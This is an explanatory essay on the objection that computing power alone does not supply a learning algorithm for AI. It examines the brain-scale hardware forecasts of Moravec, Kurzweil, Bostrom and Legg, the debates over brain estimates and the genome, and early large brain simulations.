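# "Build it and they will come": the objection that computing power alone does not supply the learning algorithm for AI

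## What the objection says and where its wording comes from

In the 1990s and 2000s the roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and several others used the speed of computers to forecast when human-level artificial intelligence (AI) would arrive. In these brain-scale forecasts, they estimated the human brain's processing power, found the year when an affordable computer should match it, and dated AI from roughly that year. The "build it and they will come" objection is that this method leaves out the software, which is half of the problem and perhaps the harder half. A computer as fast as a brain would still need a program that learns and reasons as a brain does, and nobody had one in those years. Sceptics said that because faster chips do not supply this program, knowing when the hardware will arrive is little help in predicting when AI will.

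### The basic terms

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, such as long division, that a computer can carry out. Compute is the amount of calculation that an AI system uses or has available. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP/s is a measure of speed, the number of these operations per second. Moravec used an older measure of speed, MIPS (millions of instructions per second).

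The amount of computation is easy to confuse with its speed. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, who supplied the wording of the objection, gives an example in his essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). The essay is about GPT-3, the text-predicting system that OpenAI announced in May 2020. He puts the compute used to make GPT-3 at 3,640 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s is 10^15 FLOP/s, so a machine of that speed would have needed 3,640 days, or about ten years. The total is roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP. A machine ten times as fast would have done the same work in one year.

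Most programs follow rules that a programmer has written out. A learning algorithm is a procedure by which a system changes itself in response to data so that it performs better. Programs that read printed text show the difference. According to Moravec (1998) in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the good ones of the late 1980s ran at about 10 MIPS and used hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, trainable programs appeared that could learn an unusual typeface from examples.

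A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each connection has a strength, a number that sets how much one unit affects the next. GPT-3 has 175 billion of these numbers, and a learning algorithm sets them during training. GPT-3 was trained to predict the next word in a huge collection of text from the Internet. After each batch of guesses, the algorithm shifted the strengths slightly in the direction that would have improved those guesses.

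Branwen describes what a network learns during training by tracking its error in bits per character, a bit being the information in one yes-or-no answer. Blind guessing gives an error of 8 bits. Matching the frequencies of letters and spaces lowers it to around 5, and learning a vocabulary of real words lowers it to 3 or 4. Somewhere near 2, sentences begin to make sense; human readers who do the same task get closer to 0.7. Nobody writes the spelling or grammar into the network. The learning algorithm stays the same throughout and is tiny compared with what it produces, which is why the dispute is about that algorithm. Sceptics claimed that nobody knew the procedure for acquiring knowledge, not that somebody would have to type in everything a person knows.

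Running a network means using it after training, and its compute requirements are separate from those of training. Moravec made this distinction in 1998. He imagined a factory computer, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as any that would fit in a robot, working through the training data once. The manufacturer would then copy the results into any number of robots with modest processors. The distinction matters for brain-scale forecasts because an estimate of how much the brain computes per second is an estimate of the compute needed to run a mind, and the compute needed to train one has to be estimated separately.

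Scaling, finally, means enlarging a network, its training data and its training compute while keeping the method much the same. GPT-3 was 117 times as large as GPT-2, its predecessor of the year before, and worked on the same principle. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, data or compute. The one that Branwen applies to GPT-3 is

error = 2.57 × C^(−0.048),

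where C is training compute in petaflop/s-days. With C at 3,640 the formula gives 1.73, and with a thousand times more compute it gives about 1.24. The gains are steady and expensive.

### Where the phrase comes from

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Branwen in August 2024. In the transcript on Branwen's site, *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, Branwen traces his views on AI back to the mid-2000s, when he was reading Moravec and Kurzweil. He remembers them arguing that enough computing power could lead to the discovery of a neural network design that matches the human brain, and that work on AI was basically futile until that power existed. He thought this very unlikely. He saw it as a "build it and they will come" view of progress, and found it ludicrous that a large enough supercomputer would produce the correct algorithm just by existing. He believed at the time that algorithms took deep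 insight and difficult mathematics. The idea that you could buy a lot of computers and get advanced AI out of them "just seemed like magical thinking". Patel's own edition of the interview, *Gwern*, has the same wording.

Branwen had used the phrase before. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* he recalled that when he first took an interest in AI, the case for scaling "smacked of numerology" and of "if you build it they will come" logic. He explained in brackets that there were then no general algorithms to which one could simply apply large amounts of compute.

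The expression comes from the film *Field of Dreams* (1989), in which an Iowa farmer hears a voice promise, "If you build it, he will come." He builds a baseball field in his corn, and dead players turn up. Most people misquote the line with "they" instead of "he".

Both of Branwen's accounts are recollections of the 2000s, made after he had changed his mind. In the 2020 essay he already admits that he was wrong and the advocates of scaling were right. He may well remember his old opinion as cruder than it was, and the one he had rejected as bolder than it was. The interview is also not a verbatim record, since he and Patel rearranged some questions and cut padding. The accounts are good evidence of how one attentive reader came to see the argument, but weaker evidence of what sceptics in general said at the time.

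The computer scientist Jaron Lanier made much the same objection in September 2000 in *One Half a Manifesto*, an essay on the website Edge. He doubted that Moore's Law, the steady doubling of what a chip can hold, would outpace the problems of software without "additional unforeseen intellectual achievements", and he named Kurzweil and Moravec among those whose scenarios depended on whether it would. Kurzweil's website published Lanier's *Excerpts from "One Half of a Manifesto"* (2001) the following summer, with a link to Kurzweil's response. So the two sides knew of each other's arguments, and the objection is some years older than Branwen's encounter with it, even if the baseball wording is his own.

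### The argument in four premises

No forecaster's text has to follow this exact layout, but the reasoning behind a brain-scale forecast comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. The brain computes. Its intelligence comes from the processing of information, and a machine that did equivalent processing would be equally intelligent.
2. The brain's processing power has a rough size, which one can estimate in the same units as the speed of a computer.
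3. Affordable computers will reach that size by a certain year.
4. Once they do, researchers will find the algorithm that makes such a computer intelligent, and will find it soon.

Therefore human-level AI will arrive in that year or not long after it.

The objection attacks the fourth premise. A sceptic can grant the other three. Each has critics (some philosophers deny that the brain is a computer in any useful sense, and engineers have predicted the end of chip progress many times), but those are separate objections. Without the fourth premise, the first three imply only a date by which a sufficiently powerful machine will be on sale.

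Moravec's 1998 paper is mostly about the second and third premises. It estimates the brain's processing power at 100 million MIPS and predicts cheap machines of that power in the 2020s. The philosopher Nick Bostrom went through the same stages in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He discussed estimates of the brain's processing power, then the time until hardware reaches it, and then ways of creating the software. Bostrom thus treated software as a separate step, which the caricature leaves out.

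The premises are also not fully independent. Moravec says his figure of 100 million MIPS assumes very efficient programs, which reproduce the combined function of assemblies of about a thousand neurons instead of simulating each neuron. If researchers found only an inefficient algorithm, that much computing power would not be enough to run it at human speed. So for Moravec's date to hold, the algorithm in the fourth premise must be efficient as well as correct.

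The premise held in computer chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. It looked ahead through possible moves and scored the results, a method that improved with extra speed. According to Moravec, four decades of progress in chess had taken a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, well-adjusted scoring and, above all, a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could explore. When such a method exists, a forecast of hardware is close to a forecast of results. General intelligence had no such method in the mid-2000s, or none that people recognised as one, which was the point of Branwen's remark in brackets. The fourth premise is that such a method would turn up.

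### Necessary, sufficient, or likely to lead to discovery

"Compute matters" can mean at least three things, and much of the quarrel comes from sliding between them.

If compute is *necessary*, no program will produce human-level AI on a machine far weaker than the brain. Moravec came to this view in the early 1970s. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) he recalls working on stereoscopic vision with a mainframe that was far too slow to do even that one job in real time. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought instead that existing computers were fast enough and that the missing ingredient was theory, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. The "build it" objection does not need to settle this disagreement, because someone can believe that AI requires a computer as powerful as the brain and still believe that nobody knows what to run on it.

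If compute is *sufficient*, nothing remains to be discovered once the machine exists. The phrase "magical thinking" fits this claim best, but it is hard to find a forecaster who made it. Kurzweil denied it in *One Half an Argument*, a reply to Lanier also published on Edge, where he agreed that hardware capacity is "a necessary but not sufficient condition". He repeated the point in his 2005 book, which the research group AI Impacts quotes in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, calling the software of intelligence "even more critical". In *The Singularity*, another Edge piece, he said that many observers accepted the hardware forecast and that the software was the more controversial part. An objection that refuted only sufficiency would therefore not refute Kurzweil's position.

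Whether computing power is sufficient depends on how much of it one has in mind. Theorists have defined procedures that would solve AI on paper. Branwen mentions one called AIXI, and notes that such schemes would need computers bigger than the universe. The algorithm is no longer the obstacle if computing power is unlimited, but the forecasts concerned a machine with the computing power of one brain, and the algorithm might still be the obstacle at that scale.

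That compute *makes discovery likely* is a claim about research. It says that people with faster computers have a better chance, year by year, of finding the algorithm that they lack. Put together with necessity, it gives what one can call the compute-first view: the hardware has to come before the right algorithms, and will lead to them. Moravec held a version of it as early as 1974, when by his later account he pictured a growing computer that would serve as "a platform to evolve the algorithms". Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, offered a guess with a deadline in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009): within about ten years, further work on several existing families of learning methods would yield something able to fill the role of the brain's cortex in an AI. Kurzweil expected researchers to get the algorithms by studying the brain itself. These are different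 routes, and none of them has an algorithm appearing out of nowhere. Even Branwen's hostile summary contains this weaker claim, since he has Moravec and Kurzweil say that computing power "could result in discovering" the right design. (His later explanation of how this works is trial and error, which takes a lot of compute.)

The objection therefore conflicts only with this third claim, and the disagreement is over how much a given increase in compute raises the odds of finding the algorithm and how long the wait will be. Someone who expects to wait five years and someone who expects to wait fifty both think that discovery is likely in the end, but only the first can use the year the hardware arrives to forecast AI. Moravec was firmly in the first camp. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, a summary of his 1998 book, he wrote that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the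 growth of computing power", which leaves little room for a long search after the hardware is ready.

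## How the forecasts turned brain size into a date

To get from that claim to a year, Moravec needed to estimate the brain's processing power in units that also apply to machines. Nobody can measure this directly, so he took a small piece of nervous tissue whose job is well understood, worked out how much computing power a machine needs to do the same job, and scaled that figure up to the size of the whole brain. He chose the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because robot vision researchers had already written programs that do similar work.

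Moravec had already made this comparison in a 1976 paper, which the computer-vision researcher Samuel Albanie describes in an essay excerpted in the blog post *The compute theory of everything* (2026). By Albanie's account, Moravec compared the edge detection in the human optic nerve with the computers then available at Stanford and found a gap of more than a factor of a million.

### From the retina to the whole brain

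The retina does more than record light. Its cells compare neighbouring points, and one moment with the next, and send signals about edges and motion down the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. In the 1998 essay Moravec counts each fibre as one detection and has the retina process about ten images a second. Robot vision programs need roughly 100 instructions for one such detection, so the computer equivalent of a retina is

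100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large. If the rest of the brain packs in as much computation per unit of volume as the retina does, the whole comes to 10^14 instructions per second, the 100 million MIPS of the essay.

These figures are estimates only to the nearest power of ten. Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. If it were a full square centimetre, the brain would be only 30,000 times as large as the retina, which would cut the answer to a third.

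His book *Mind Children* (1988) had arrived at 10^13, a tenth of his later estimate. Moravec explained in 2004 that both estimates started from 10^9 for the retina, but the first scaled it up by number of neurons and the second by volume. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and a simple count treats large and small cells equally. The neuron count was also rough, since the 1988 result implies that the brain has 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, while the 1998 essay's figures of 100 billion and 100 million differ by a factor of 1,000 and would have given only 10^12.

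In a comment published alongside the essay, Anders Sandberg objected to comparing the volumes of such different tissues. The retina is flat, repetitive and highly optimised, while the cortex (the brain's outer layer) is a dense three-dimensional network that may do far more computing. Moravec answered that evolution can produce two small neurons as easily as one of twice the size, using the same materials and energy, so it should maximise the computation per unit of volume, whatever the number of cells. He granted that the retina might still be a poor sample. The figure of 10^14 would be too high if the retina is unusually dense because vision matters so much and the retina has to be so thin, or too low if the need for transparency has limited its density.

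Sandberg also made a different kind of estimate. He divided the cortex into about 10^8 columns of neurons, assumed that each connects to one in a hundred of the others, and counted 100 signals a second on each of the resulting 10^14 links. At one instruction per signal, that makes 10^16 instructions per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec thought little of estimates that count signals, although his own first attempt, written up in 1974, had counted switching operations in the brain and arrived at 10^12. He cared about the result that a piece of tissue delivers: "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it". The two men disagreed, in effect, about how much of the brain's activity a machine would have to copy.

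Moravec used chess to check the retina figure. A chess program on an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine a position, so Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second were equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for a whole brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov can apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and concluded that the close match supported the retina figure. The support is weak because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and one could also have called a third or a three-hundredth plausible.

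### From a brain estimate to a year

The rest is arithmetic on a price trend. If the computing power that a fixed sum buys doubles at a steady rate, then

year = start year + doubling time × log2(brain estimate / present power for that sum).

The base-2 logarithm of the gap is the number of doublings needed to close it, which is 3 for a factor of 8 and about 10 for a factor of 1,000.

Moravec's data run from hand calculation in 1892 to a Gateway home computer of 1997, which delivered 119 MIPS per $1,000. A brain-scale computer, at 100 million MIPS, would need about 840,000 times as much power, or 19.7 doublings. By his account, computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War and every 18 months in the 1980s, and seemed to be doubling every 12 months in the late 1990s. At the fastest rate, a brain-scale computer would cost $1,000 in 2017, at the middle rate in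 2026 or 2027, and at the slowest in 2036. Moravec himself predicted the 2020s, with the power reaching home computers before 2030. He therefore did not rely on the fastest rate, even though he suspected that the pace might quicken further.

Doubts about the retina calculation had rather little effect on the forecast date, because even a large error in the brain estimate changes the date by relatively few years. If the estimate is ten times too low, the machine needs log2(10), or about 3.3, further doublings, which take five years at 18 months each. Bostrom likewise said that another factor of ten would add three to five years to his own forecast. Forecasters who used the same price trend could therefore disagree about the brain by a factor of a thousand and still arrive at dates within about fifteen years of each other.

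An error in the doubling time shifts the date more, because it applies to all twenty doublings. Going from 12 months to 24 moves the date by twenty years. The date also depends on the price of the computer. Moravec estimated that the largest supercomputers of 1998, which cost tens of millions of dollars, were already within a factor of a hundred of the brain's computing power, and that their successors would pass it within a decade. He used the $1,000 machine because he thought nobody would tie up a rare supercomputer to imitate one human being when millions of people were available at low cost.

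In 1974 Moravec reckoned that a million of Intel's new single-chip computers, wired together, could reach his estimate of 10^12 operations per second in about ten years, given a few billion dollars and an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme. By the end of the 1970s it was clear that no such programme would happen, and he thought instead that a supercomputer could reach it in about twenty years, if people tried as hard as the weapons laboratories did. By the mid-1980s that seemed unlikely too. *Mind Children* made the forecast depend on ordinary buyers, and predicted 10^13 operations per second in a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030.

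The 1990s version required ten times the power at a tenth of the price, or a hundred times as much computing power per dollar, but the date stayed at about 2030. New data showed that the cost of computing had been falling faster than he had assumed, which roughly cancelled the change. The date's stability was therefore partly a coincidence, even though it looks like confirmation.

These dates are all for hardware, and Moravec is less definite about when AI itself would follow. He compares human abilities to a landscape slowly flooded by rising water. Arithmetic went under first, and chess and theorem-proving were going under as he wrote. The highest peaks, such as social interaction and hand-eye coordination, would be submerged "within another half century", or by the late 2040s, some twenty years after the hardware arrives. In a reply to one commenter, though, he allows no gap after the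 hardware, saying that he is happy to work patiently towards "AI around 2020".

### The evidence that AI performance follows hardware

A date for hardware is only useful if better hardware brings better AI. Moravec believed that AI performance tends to improve as fast as researchers get access to faster machines, and most of his evidence comes from perception. Thirty years of work on robot vision had shown that 1 MIPS was enough to follow a white line or spot in real time. With 10 MIPS a program could track complex grey patches, as cruise missiles did, and with 100 MIPS it could follow a road, as Carnegie Mellon's self-driving Navlab vehicles did on long trips. About 1,000 MIPS would give a robot a coarse three-dimensional sense of its surroundings. He extrapolated that finding objects in clutter would take 10,000 MIPS, because existing programs took about an hour to do it at 10 MIPS.

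Text recognition had improved over the same range, and speech recognition followed the same pattern. In 1992 a group at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated Sphinx II, which had a vocabulary of several thousand words and could transcribe continuous speech from arbitrary English speakers. It ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of special circuitry, and had learned its word detectors from hundreds of hours of recordings by volunteers.

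Moravec argues that AI's long record of disappointment is consistent with hardware setting the pace, because AI programs did not benefit from the improvement in computers. General computer power grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, he says, but the power available to an AI program hardly moved from 1 MIPS, and the field "marked time" for thirty years. Budgets fell and the number of research groups grew, so laboratories bought cheaper machines rather than more powerful ones. In the 1960s their computers cost a few million dollars. In the early 1980s many groups bought a VAX for $100,000, and a few years later individual researchers had their own $10,000 workstations, still at about 1 MIPS. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled yearly and reached 500 MIPS by 1998. In those years robots began to drive across the country, and a theorem-proving program settled a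 conjecture in algebra that had eluded mathematicians for sixty years.

Chess serves as a rough control group for this account. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for publicity, so chess escaped the freeze. Its programs rose from a rating of about 800 in 1956, which Moravec labels "infant", to over 2700 in 1997, while the rest of AI had little to show for most of that time. This is better evidence than computing power and AI performance both rising in the 1990s. But chess already had a method that improved with speed, and other fields may not have had one. In text recognition, programs went from hand-built to trainable as the hardware improved. Moravec thought the extra power made learning worthwhile, but his examples don't show how much of the progress came from the hardware and how much from the new programs.

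The economist Robin Hanson made two further objections in the published comments. One was that Moravec had picked fields that many AI researchers avoided because those fields seemed limited by computing power. These researchers worked instead on problems that seemed limited by knowledge, where programs fail for lack of knowledge about the world, and there is no particular reason for progress on such problems to follow the speed of machines. Moravec replied that the researchers had made a "giant mistake" in trying to skim off the conscious surface of thought, since most intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous computing power and knowledge. When Hanson pressed him on whether the rule held for acquiring that knowledge, Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases. He still took computer power to be the pacing factor under current circumstances, which is a much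 weaker claim than a general law.

Hanson also asked whose computer counts. If it is the typical researcher's, the field could speed up AI by firing most researchers and giving their money to the rest. If it is the best machine in the field, the Connection Machines have to be included, since some laboratories owned these parallel supercomputers before the thirty years were over. Moravec tried one with 4,096 processors in 1992, but never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it for his robot program, compared with 20 from his desktop workstation.

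Moravec illustrated the effect of firing researchers with an example that uses the dating formula in another form. Suppose that 1,000 researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer, that AI needs 100 million MIPS, and that the cost of computing halves every year. The hardware is ready in year 20. Firing half of the researchers and doubling the power of the others' computers brings the date forward to year 19. Keeping only ten, each with a machine that costs a hundred times as much, brings it forward to year 14. Moravec said he did not believe that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries in that time, but the formula does not take into account how many discoveries are needed.

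### Kurzweil, Bostrom and Legg

Other forecasters used the same arithmetic with different inputs. In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, a column for *Library Journal*, Kurzweil (1992) multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations a second per connection, to get 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. He compared this with a specialised Ricoh machine that simulated 128 million connections a second, about 150 million times too few. Closing that gap would take 27 doublings, which at 18 months each would take until 2033.

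Kurzweil's date was 2012. He held that Moore's Law doubles both the number of computing elements and the speed of each one, so a parallel machine becomes four times as fast every 18 months, doubling every nine. His example was Ricoh's newest model, which was 12 times as fast as the one from two years earlier. His brain estimate was 200 times Moravec's, but the short doubling time still gave him an earlier date. He expected a personal machine to match the brain's memory in 2019. He already cautioned in the column that hardware alone is not enough.

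Bostrom used both kinds of brain estimate as the ends of a range. His upper estimate was roughly 10^17 operations per second, based on 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses (connections) each, 100 signals a second along each synapse and about 5 bits per signal. His lower estimate was Moravec's 10^14. He thought the true figure might be much lower than the upper estimate because large pools of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to be detectable above the noise, and a program would not need to repeat all that work.

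The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. Assuming that speed doubled every 12 to 18 months, Bostrom calculated that the world's best machines would reach his low estimate of the brain's processing power between 2004 and 2008, and his high estimate between 2015 and 2024. He wrote that AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years longer for machines that fast.

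In 2005 Bostrom added a much higher estimate of about 2 × 10^19 operations per second. This was for simulating the whole brain at the level of detail planned by the Blue Brain project, a Swiss effort with IBM to model brain tissue cell by cell. The figure is 200,000 times the low estimate. Although the formula is not very sensitive to such differences, a factor this large still delays the forecast date by 18 to 26 years. Bostrom treated the figure as an upper bound because he thought a mind could run on something much simpler.

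Legg had stopped relying on a brain estimate by the end of 2009. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* he extrapolated the speed of the fastest supercomputers to about 10^18 FLOP/s by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030. He concluded that computing power was unlikely to be the obstacle any more, and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. He forecast the arrival of human-level AI itself, with 2025 as the most likely year, a mean of 2028, and a 90% chance that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

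Legg had told a London audience much the same a few weeks before. Wood (2009) reports in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* that Legg's scenario for the early 2020s rested on three assumptions. The only one about hardware was that desktop computers with a speed of 10^15 FLOP/s would be widely available. The others were that researchers would have powerful algorithms for deep belief networks, a kind of many-layered neural network, and that they would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Wood thought the hardware assumption was a modest extrapolation and not very contentious.

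| Forecast | Brain estimate (operations per second) | Machine | Date | What would exist by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, *Mind Children* (1988) | 10^13 | $10,000 computer | about 2020 or 2030 | Hardware |
| Kurzweil (1992) | 2 × 10^16 | Personal neural computer | 2012 for speed, 2019 for memory | Hardware only |
| Moravec (1998) | 10^14 | $1,000 home computer | 2020s | Hardware; machines that match people at everything by the late 2040s |
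| Bostrom (1998), low estimate | 10^14 | Fastest supercomputer | 2004 to 2008 | Hardware |
| Bostrom (1998), high estimate | 10^17 | Fastest supercomputer | 2015 to 2024 | Hardware |
| Legg (2009) | None used | Supercomputer of 10^18 FLOP/s by 2020 | 2025 most likely; 90% range 2018 to 2036 | Human-level AI |

The table lists no date for AI itself from Bostrom, though a reader might have inferred one from his abstract, where he promises "the case for believing" in superhuman AI within the first third of the century. In 2008 he explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, that one could also make a case against, and that he gave superintelligence by 2033 a probability of less than 50%.

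Carl Shulman objected to Legg's range in a comment under the post. He asked how anyone could be 90% confident of an eighteen-year window when people with comparable knowledge of AI and neuroscience disagreed. Legg answered that very few people followed both neuroscience and the growth of computing power with general AI in mind. He said the few he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, but admitted that they were quite likely a biased sample.

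## How the forecasters expected the learning algorithm to be found

Kurzweil's and Legg's dates both depended on discoveries that nobody had yet made. Expecting those discoveries would be "magical thinking" only if the forecasters had no idea how they would come about. Kurzweil wanted to copy the brain's methods, the young Moravec wanted to evolve new ones, and Bostrom described a general network that would learn from a rich stream of sensory data.

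### Copying the brain's methods

Kurzweil set out the most detailed plan in July 2001, in his reply to Lanier on Edge. Researchers would scan the brain in ever finer detail, work out what each region does to the signals passing through it, and write programs that do the same. Where engineers understood what a cluster of neurons computes, they could replace it with an ordinary algorithm that gives the same output, often with much less computation, so the programs would not have to imitate every neuron. The result would be models of several hundred brain regions, which AI researchers would combine with their own methods.

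Kurzweil's main evidence was the work of Lloyd Watts, who had modelled more than a dozen brain regions involved in hearing. According to Kurzweil, Watts's software matched the results of subtle experiments on human listeners. A speech recogniser that used it as a first stage could pick out one speaker against background sounds, which no automatic system had managed before.

Kurzweil thought it conservative to expect models of all the brain's regions within thirty years. In the same Edge reply, he told Lanier that he expected the hardware by 2020 and the software around 2030, so he allowed about ten years after the hardware arrived for the algorithm to be found. Branwen leaves out this delay in his recollection.

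The thirty-year forecast is less ambitious than it may sound. If Watts's dozen regions were the start and "several hundred" means about 400, the number of modelled regions had to double only once every six years. Kurzweil believed that the speed and cost-effectiveness of brain scanning were doubling every year. The six-year figure assumes that all regions are equally hard to model, but hearing may be one of the easier cases because an experimenter can control exactly what goes into the ear.

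Kurzweil (2000) also suggested that one could scan a particular brain, such as his own, and recreate its connections and chemical concentrations in a powerful enough computer. Once the technology had matured, a copy made in 2035 would act like him. Its makers would need to understand local processes, such as how one neuron affects the next, but not how the whole brain produces thought. They would not have to discover the algorithm, because the scan would already contain it.

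Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves disputed this in a 2011 essay for *MIT Technology Review*. In a passage quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they compare a brain scan to a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy, which is not enough to simulate flight without knowledge of how all the parts work together. Lincoln Cannon replied in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011) that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand.

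Cannon is right that a simulation doesn't need a theory of the whole, but it does need a correct rule for each part, which a wiring diagram doesn't supply. The roundworm *C. elegans* has about three hundred neurons, and biologists had already mapped all their connections when the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung discussed the worm in *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a book excerpt in Scientific American. Yet nobody had come close to simulating its entire nervous system. Researchers lacked good models of the worm's neurons, and the map did not even show which connections excite the next cell and which inhibit it.

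In his answer to Allen and Greaves, quoted at length in the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), Kurzweil denied proposing to simulate a whole brain from the bottom up without understanding what its parts compute. His main plan therefore requires a large amount of neuroscience.

### The argument from the genome

Kurzweil argued that there was less to understand than people feared. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, and he told Lanier that 23 million remain after removing the repetitions, less than in Microsoft Word. The brain has some 100 trillion connections, and by his estimate describing them would take a million times as much information as the genome holds. The genome therefore cannot specify each connection, and must instead specify processes that start from partly random wiring and let the brain organise itself through experience. If so, the initial design is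 a program of ordinary size.

By 2010 Kurzweil had revised his calculation, putting the compressed genome at 50 million bytes. He assigned about half of that to the brain and equated that half with a million lines of code. PZ Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, attacked the calculation that August in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. "The genome is not the program; it's the data," he wrote, objecting that the genome does not contain the brain's design. He argued that it contains molecular tools and the conditions under which cells use them, and that the brain takes shape as billions of cells interact with one another and with their surroundings.

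One of Myers's examples was RHEB, a small protein active in the brain. He estimated that Kurzweil's method would reduce it to about 12 bytes of code. But nobody can tell from those bytes what the protein does. Biologists had to find out by experiment how it acts on other proteins and, through them, on cell growth. A simulation that started from the genome would need such knowledge for every protein involved.

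Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to work from the genome and had cited it only to show that a comparable system would not need trillions of lines of code. In a second post, *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010), Myers quoted this reply and rejected this more limited use of the genome too. He said that the number of transistors in an Intel processor does not limit the complexity of the software people write for it, and that building a perfect emulator of the chip would not also produce the game *Halo*.

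Much of the first post criticizes a plan that Kurzweil did not have. Its processor comparison is the better argument, but much of what a newborn brain lacks is what people learn, and machines can learn too. Kurzweil made this point to Allen and Greaves, granting that experience adds a lot of information to the brain but saying the same is true of AI systems. Kurzweil and the blogger differ over where the information that isn't in the genome comes from. If most of it comes from learning, a short design may be enough. If the chemistry of a growing embryo supplies much of it, the byte count leaves out the machinery that reads the genome, which could be very hard to replace.

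Even a correct limit on the size of the design can't be used to predict how long people will take to find it. Twenty-five million bytes are 200 million bits, so there are 2^200,000,000 possible files of that length. Nobody would search through them blindly, but researchers could easily be stuck for decades on a program that would fit on a disc. The genome argument suggests that the algorithm is small enough to write down, which answers the objection that a mind is too complicated to program, but it doesn't support the date of 2030.

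### Whether understanding speeds up

Kurzweil based the date on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that information technologies improve exponentially. Allen and Greaves doubted that this holds for knowledge of the brain, where they expected a "complexity brake" to slow progress. In a paragraph that the economist Arnold Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they argue that evolution and experience have refined each of the brain's circuits separately, unlike a computer's billions of identical transistors. They say each closer look reveals more variation, so the brain gets harder to understand as scientists learn more.

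Kurzweil replied that the genome is too small to hold a separate design for every circuit in the brain. Those designs would take up hundreds of trillions of bytes, and the genome has room for only tens of millions, so the brain must reuse the same designs many times. He counted about a billion pattern-recognising modules in the cortex, and billions of repeated patterns in the cerebellum, a region that helps to control movement. Researchers who understood one module would therefore understand a large part of the brain.

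Myers had already heard about the modules, and agreed that the cortex consists of broad arrays of similar elements. But he thought the elements also differ from one another in shape and connections, and that a model with identical neurons throughout would not work. This is partly the same disagreement as before, since the differences may be the results of learning. Neither man could tell how many of these differences a machine could ignore.

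Allen and Greaves also pointed out that the law of accelerating returns is not a law of physics and will hold only until it fails. Kurzweil compared it to thermodynamics, where the behaviour of a gas is highly predictable even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule. He said that individual research projects are similarly unpredictable, but that the overall trend can be predicted.

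The comparison works best for quantities that someone has measured. Moravec could plot the price of computing back to 1892. Kurzweil could perhaps plot the resolution of brain scanners, but scans are only the raw material, and he had no comparable curve for scientists' understanding of the brain. Myers complained that Kurzweil had not said how much of the brain researchers already understood, how much they needed to understand, or how fast they were closing the gap.

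The critics had no better numbers than the forecasters. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks their essay into steps and finds too little support for its claim that progress is too slow. Judging either side would require comparable measures of progress in brain science and in AI. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) takes a position between Myers and Kurzweil. It accepts the broad exponential trend but doubts that anyone can apply it to a particular technology, which has its own unforeseeable obstacles and breakthroughs. Predicting the date of a particular discovery would require applying the trend in that way.

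### The brain-sized simulations

Several groups meanwhile used large computers to simulate networks on the scale of a brain. Eugene Izhikevich finished the biggest simulation in October 2005. According to his account, which Kulchenko reproduces in *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*, the model had 100 billion neurons and almost 10^15 synapses. Simulating one second took 50 days on a cluster of 27 processors. The network produced alpha and gamma rhythms, which are electrical wave patterns also found in living brains, and groups of its neurons moved between active and quiet states. This version could not learn because it left out plasticity, the changes in synapses through which a brain learns.

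The run offers a rough check on the brain estimates in the forecasts. Twenty-seven processors running at 3 billion cycles a second for 50 days complete about 3.5 × 10^17 cycles. If each cycle did one operation, a computer would need three to four times the computing power of Bostrom's high estimate for the brain to run the model in real time. Such a computer could have produced the same rhythms at natural speed in 2005.

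The Blue Brain project, which Henry Markram's institute in Lausanne began in 2005, put realism before size. Computerwoche's *Blue brain power* describes a first simulation of 25,000 simple neurons, which took 60 seconds, and plans for 10,000 complex ones. Seung explains that each detailed model neuron consisted of hundreds of interacting electrical compartments, and that Markram's laboratory based these neurons on measurements of real cells. Nobody had mapped the connections of a cortex, so the model placed synapses at random among the points where the branches of neurons touch. In 2009 Markram said that a human brain could be built within ten years, a claim that Scientific American later mentioned alongside his attack on a rival.

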